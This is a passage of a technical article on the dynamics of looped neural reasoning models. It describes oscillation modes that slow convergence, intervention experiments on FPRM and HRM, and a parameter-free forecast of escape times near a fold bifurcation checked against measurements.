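u_{t+1} = S u_t

e_{t+1} = A e_t + B u_t

The matrices S, A and B come from the Jacobian. The oscillation evolves independently of the rest of the state but continues to drive it. If the oscillation decays more slowly than e would by itself, e can't settle until the oscillation has died down.

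Consider an example in which u and e are single numbers that both start at 1, with S = −0.95, A = 0.5 and B = 0.5. Without the oscillation, e falls below 0.001 after 10 steps, compared with 114 steps when the oscillation is present. Halving the initial oscillation reduces the 114 steps by only about 13, because the remaining half fades at the same slow rate.

Park and Rusch made the corresponding change in the real models. They waited until the state was close to the solution, multiplied u once by 1, ½ or 0, left e unchanged, and then let the unmodified network continue. They had already calculated, from the Jacobian alone, how the rest of the state should respond and how much sooner it should settle. The measurements closely matched these predictions in both models, and removing the oscillation did not change FPRM's answer. In a related comparison, removing the leading mode's contribution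 lowered the median settling time from 218 to 162 layer evaluations in FPRM and from 768 to 672 in HRM.

This confirms that the oscillation delays settling near a solution. The prediction was fairly safe, because any smooth map is almost linear close enough to a fixed point, and the researchers selected cases in which the oscillation was the slowest mode. It also applies to a stage when the model has essentially found its answer.

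Intervening earlier gave a different result. From a chosen moment on, the intervention halved the part of every FPRM update that lay along the alternating direction, with that direction estimated from the updates just before. Final accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 13.1) when the intervention started before the answer had stabilised, and didn't change when it started afterwards. A control intervention, also early, removed a comparable amount of movement along a direction that did not oscillate, and accuracy fell by 1.1 points (interval 0 to 2.8).

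The early intervention suggests that alternating movement helps the model find the answer, whereas the late intervention alone would have suggested that the oscillation is useless. But the two confidence intervals overlap, so the experiment doesn't firmly establish that removing the oscillation hurts more than removing other movement. The early direction also comes from recent updates rather than from the Jacobian at the solution, so it may not be the mode that slows settling later.

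Park and Rusch built a new model that makes one kind of motion irrelevant instead of damping oscillations. Rotating all the components of a token's vector by a common phase has no effect on its output or on the rest of its computation, so the model can stop while this rotation continues. On hard Sudoku puzzles, it stopped after a median of 27 steps and had a wrong answer at 0.1% of its stops, compared with 122 steps and 8.9% for FPRM. Because the design ensures that the rotation is irrelevant, no intervention is needed to establish this, but the design doesn't show which of FPRM's oscillations are dispensable.

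### A forecast with nothing left to fit

A prediction is most informative when the analyst can't adjust it after seeing the result. Howe's prediction about removing the added vector from his parity models was useful for this reason, even though it was wrong. Kim derived a prediction, with no adjustable parameters, of how long a fold network takes to abandon a decision once the evidence contradicts it.

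At the fold, the fixed point for the opposed decision has just vanished. Let ε be the amount by which the evidence exceeds the value at which this happens, and let u be the state's distance from the vanished point along the slow direction. All other directions fade quickly, so near the fold the update is approximately

u_{t+1} = u_t + gε + bu_t²

Here g describes how strongly the evidence pushes the state, and b how sharply the update map curves. Both are derivatives that one can calculate from the trained network. Starting from u = 0, the state creeps away and then accelerates. The time it takes is

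τ = π / (2√(gbε))

so evidence four times as far above the fold halves the time. If the evidence is the same amount ε below the fold, the fixed point still exists, and its largest eigenvalue is

λ = 1 − 2√(gbε)

Multiplying τ by 1 − λ cancels g, b and ε and leaves π.

The one-unit network follows the same rule. At its fold, g is 0.5 and b is about 1.41. With the input 0.0001 above the critical value, the formula gives a time of 187 steps. With the input 0.0001 below it, the eigenvalue is 0.983, or 0.0168 short of 1. The product of 187 and 0.0168 is 3.14.

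Kim measured these quantities in seven fold networks with states of 16 to 20 numbers. The uncertainties are standard deviations across networks.

| Quantity | Forecast | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Escape time divided by its forecast | 1 | 1.0063 ± 0.0255 |
| Distance of the eigenvalue from 1, divided by its forecast | 1 | 1.0016 ± 0.0082 |
| Escape time multiplied by the eigenvalue's distance from 1 | π (3.1416) | 3.146 ± 0.017 |

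The match with π confirms that the slowdown comes from a fold and that one direction is enough to describe it. It provides little information about any particular network, because every ordinary fold gives the same number. The first two rows are more specific to each network because they use its own values of g and b.

The formula also predicts how many problems remain unsolved after N iterations. An escape takes longer than N only if ε is below a threshold proportional to 1/N². If the problems are spread evenly over a range of ε that starts at the fold, the unsolved share is also proportional to 1/N². Kim tested this on 84,000 problems. Where the formula predicted that 1% would remain, the measured shares for the seven networks were between 0.70% and 1.10%. Kim chose the even spread, and a real set of problems could be distributed differently.

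The Neimark–Sacker network has no equivalent of these formulas, because its fixed point never disappears. The fixed point becomes unstable when the evidence reaches 0.0386, and nearby states then start to circle it about once every 42 iterations. They move to the other decision only when the evidence exceeds about 0.0497, 29% more. An analyst who assumed that this network worked like a fold network with the same accuracy would have made the wrong forecast. This result comes from a single network, so it doesn't show how Neimark–Sacker networks behave in general.

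All these times count iterations on a fixed input. The networks receive their evidence through a single input token, so the forecast does not cover longer sequences, and it remains untested on models of a practical size. Kim proposes recording how many iterations a large looped model needs for each problem and checking whether the share still unsolved after N iterations falls as 1/N². That result would be consistent with a fold but would not establish one, because the exponent also depends on how many problems lie close to the critical difficulty.
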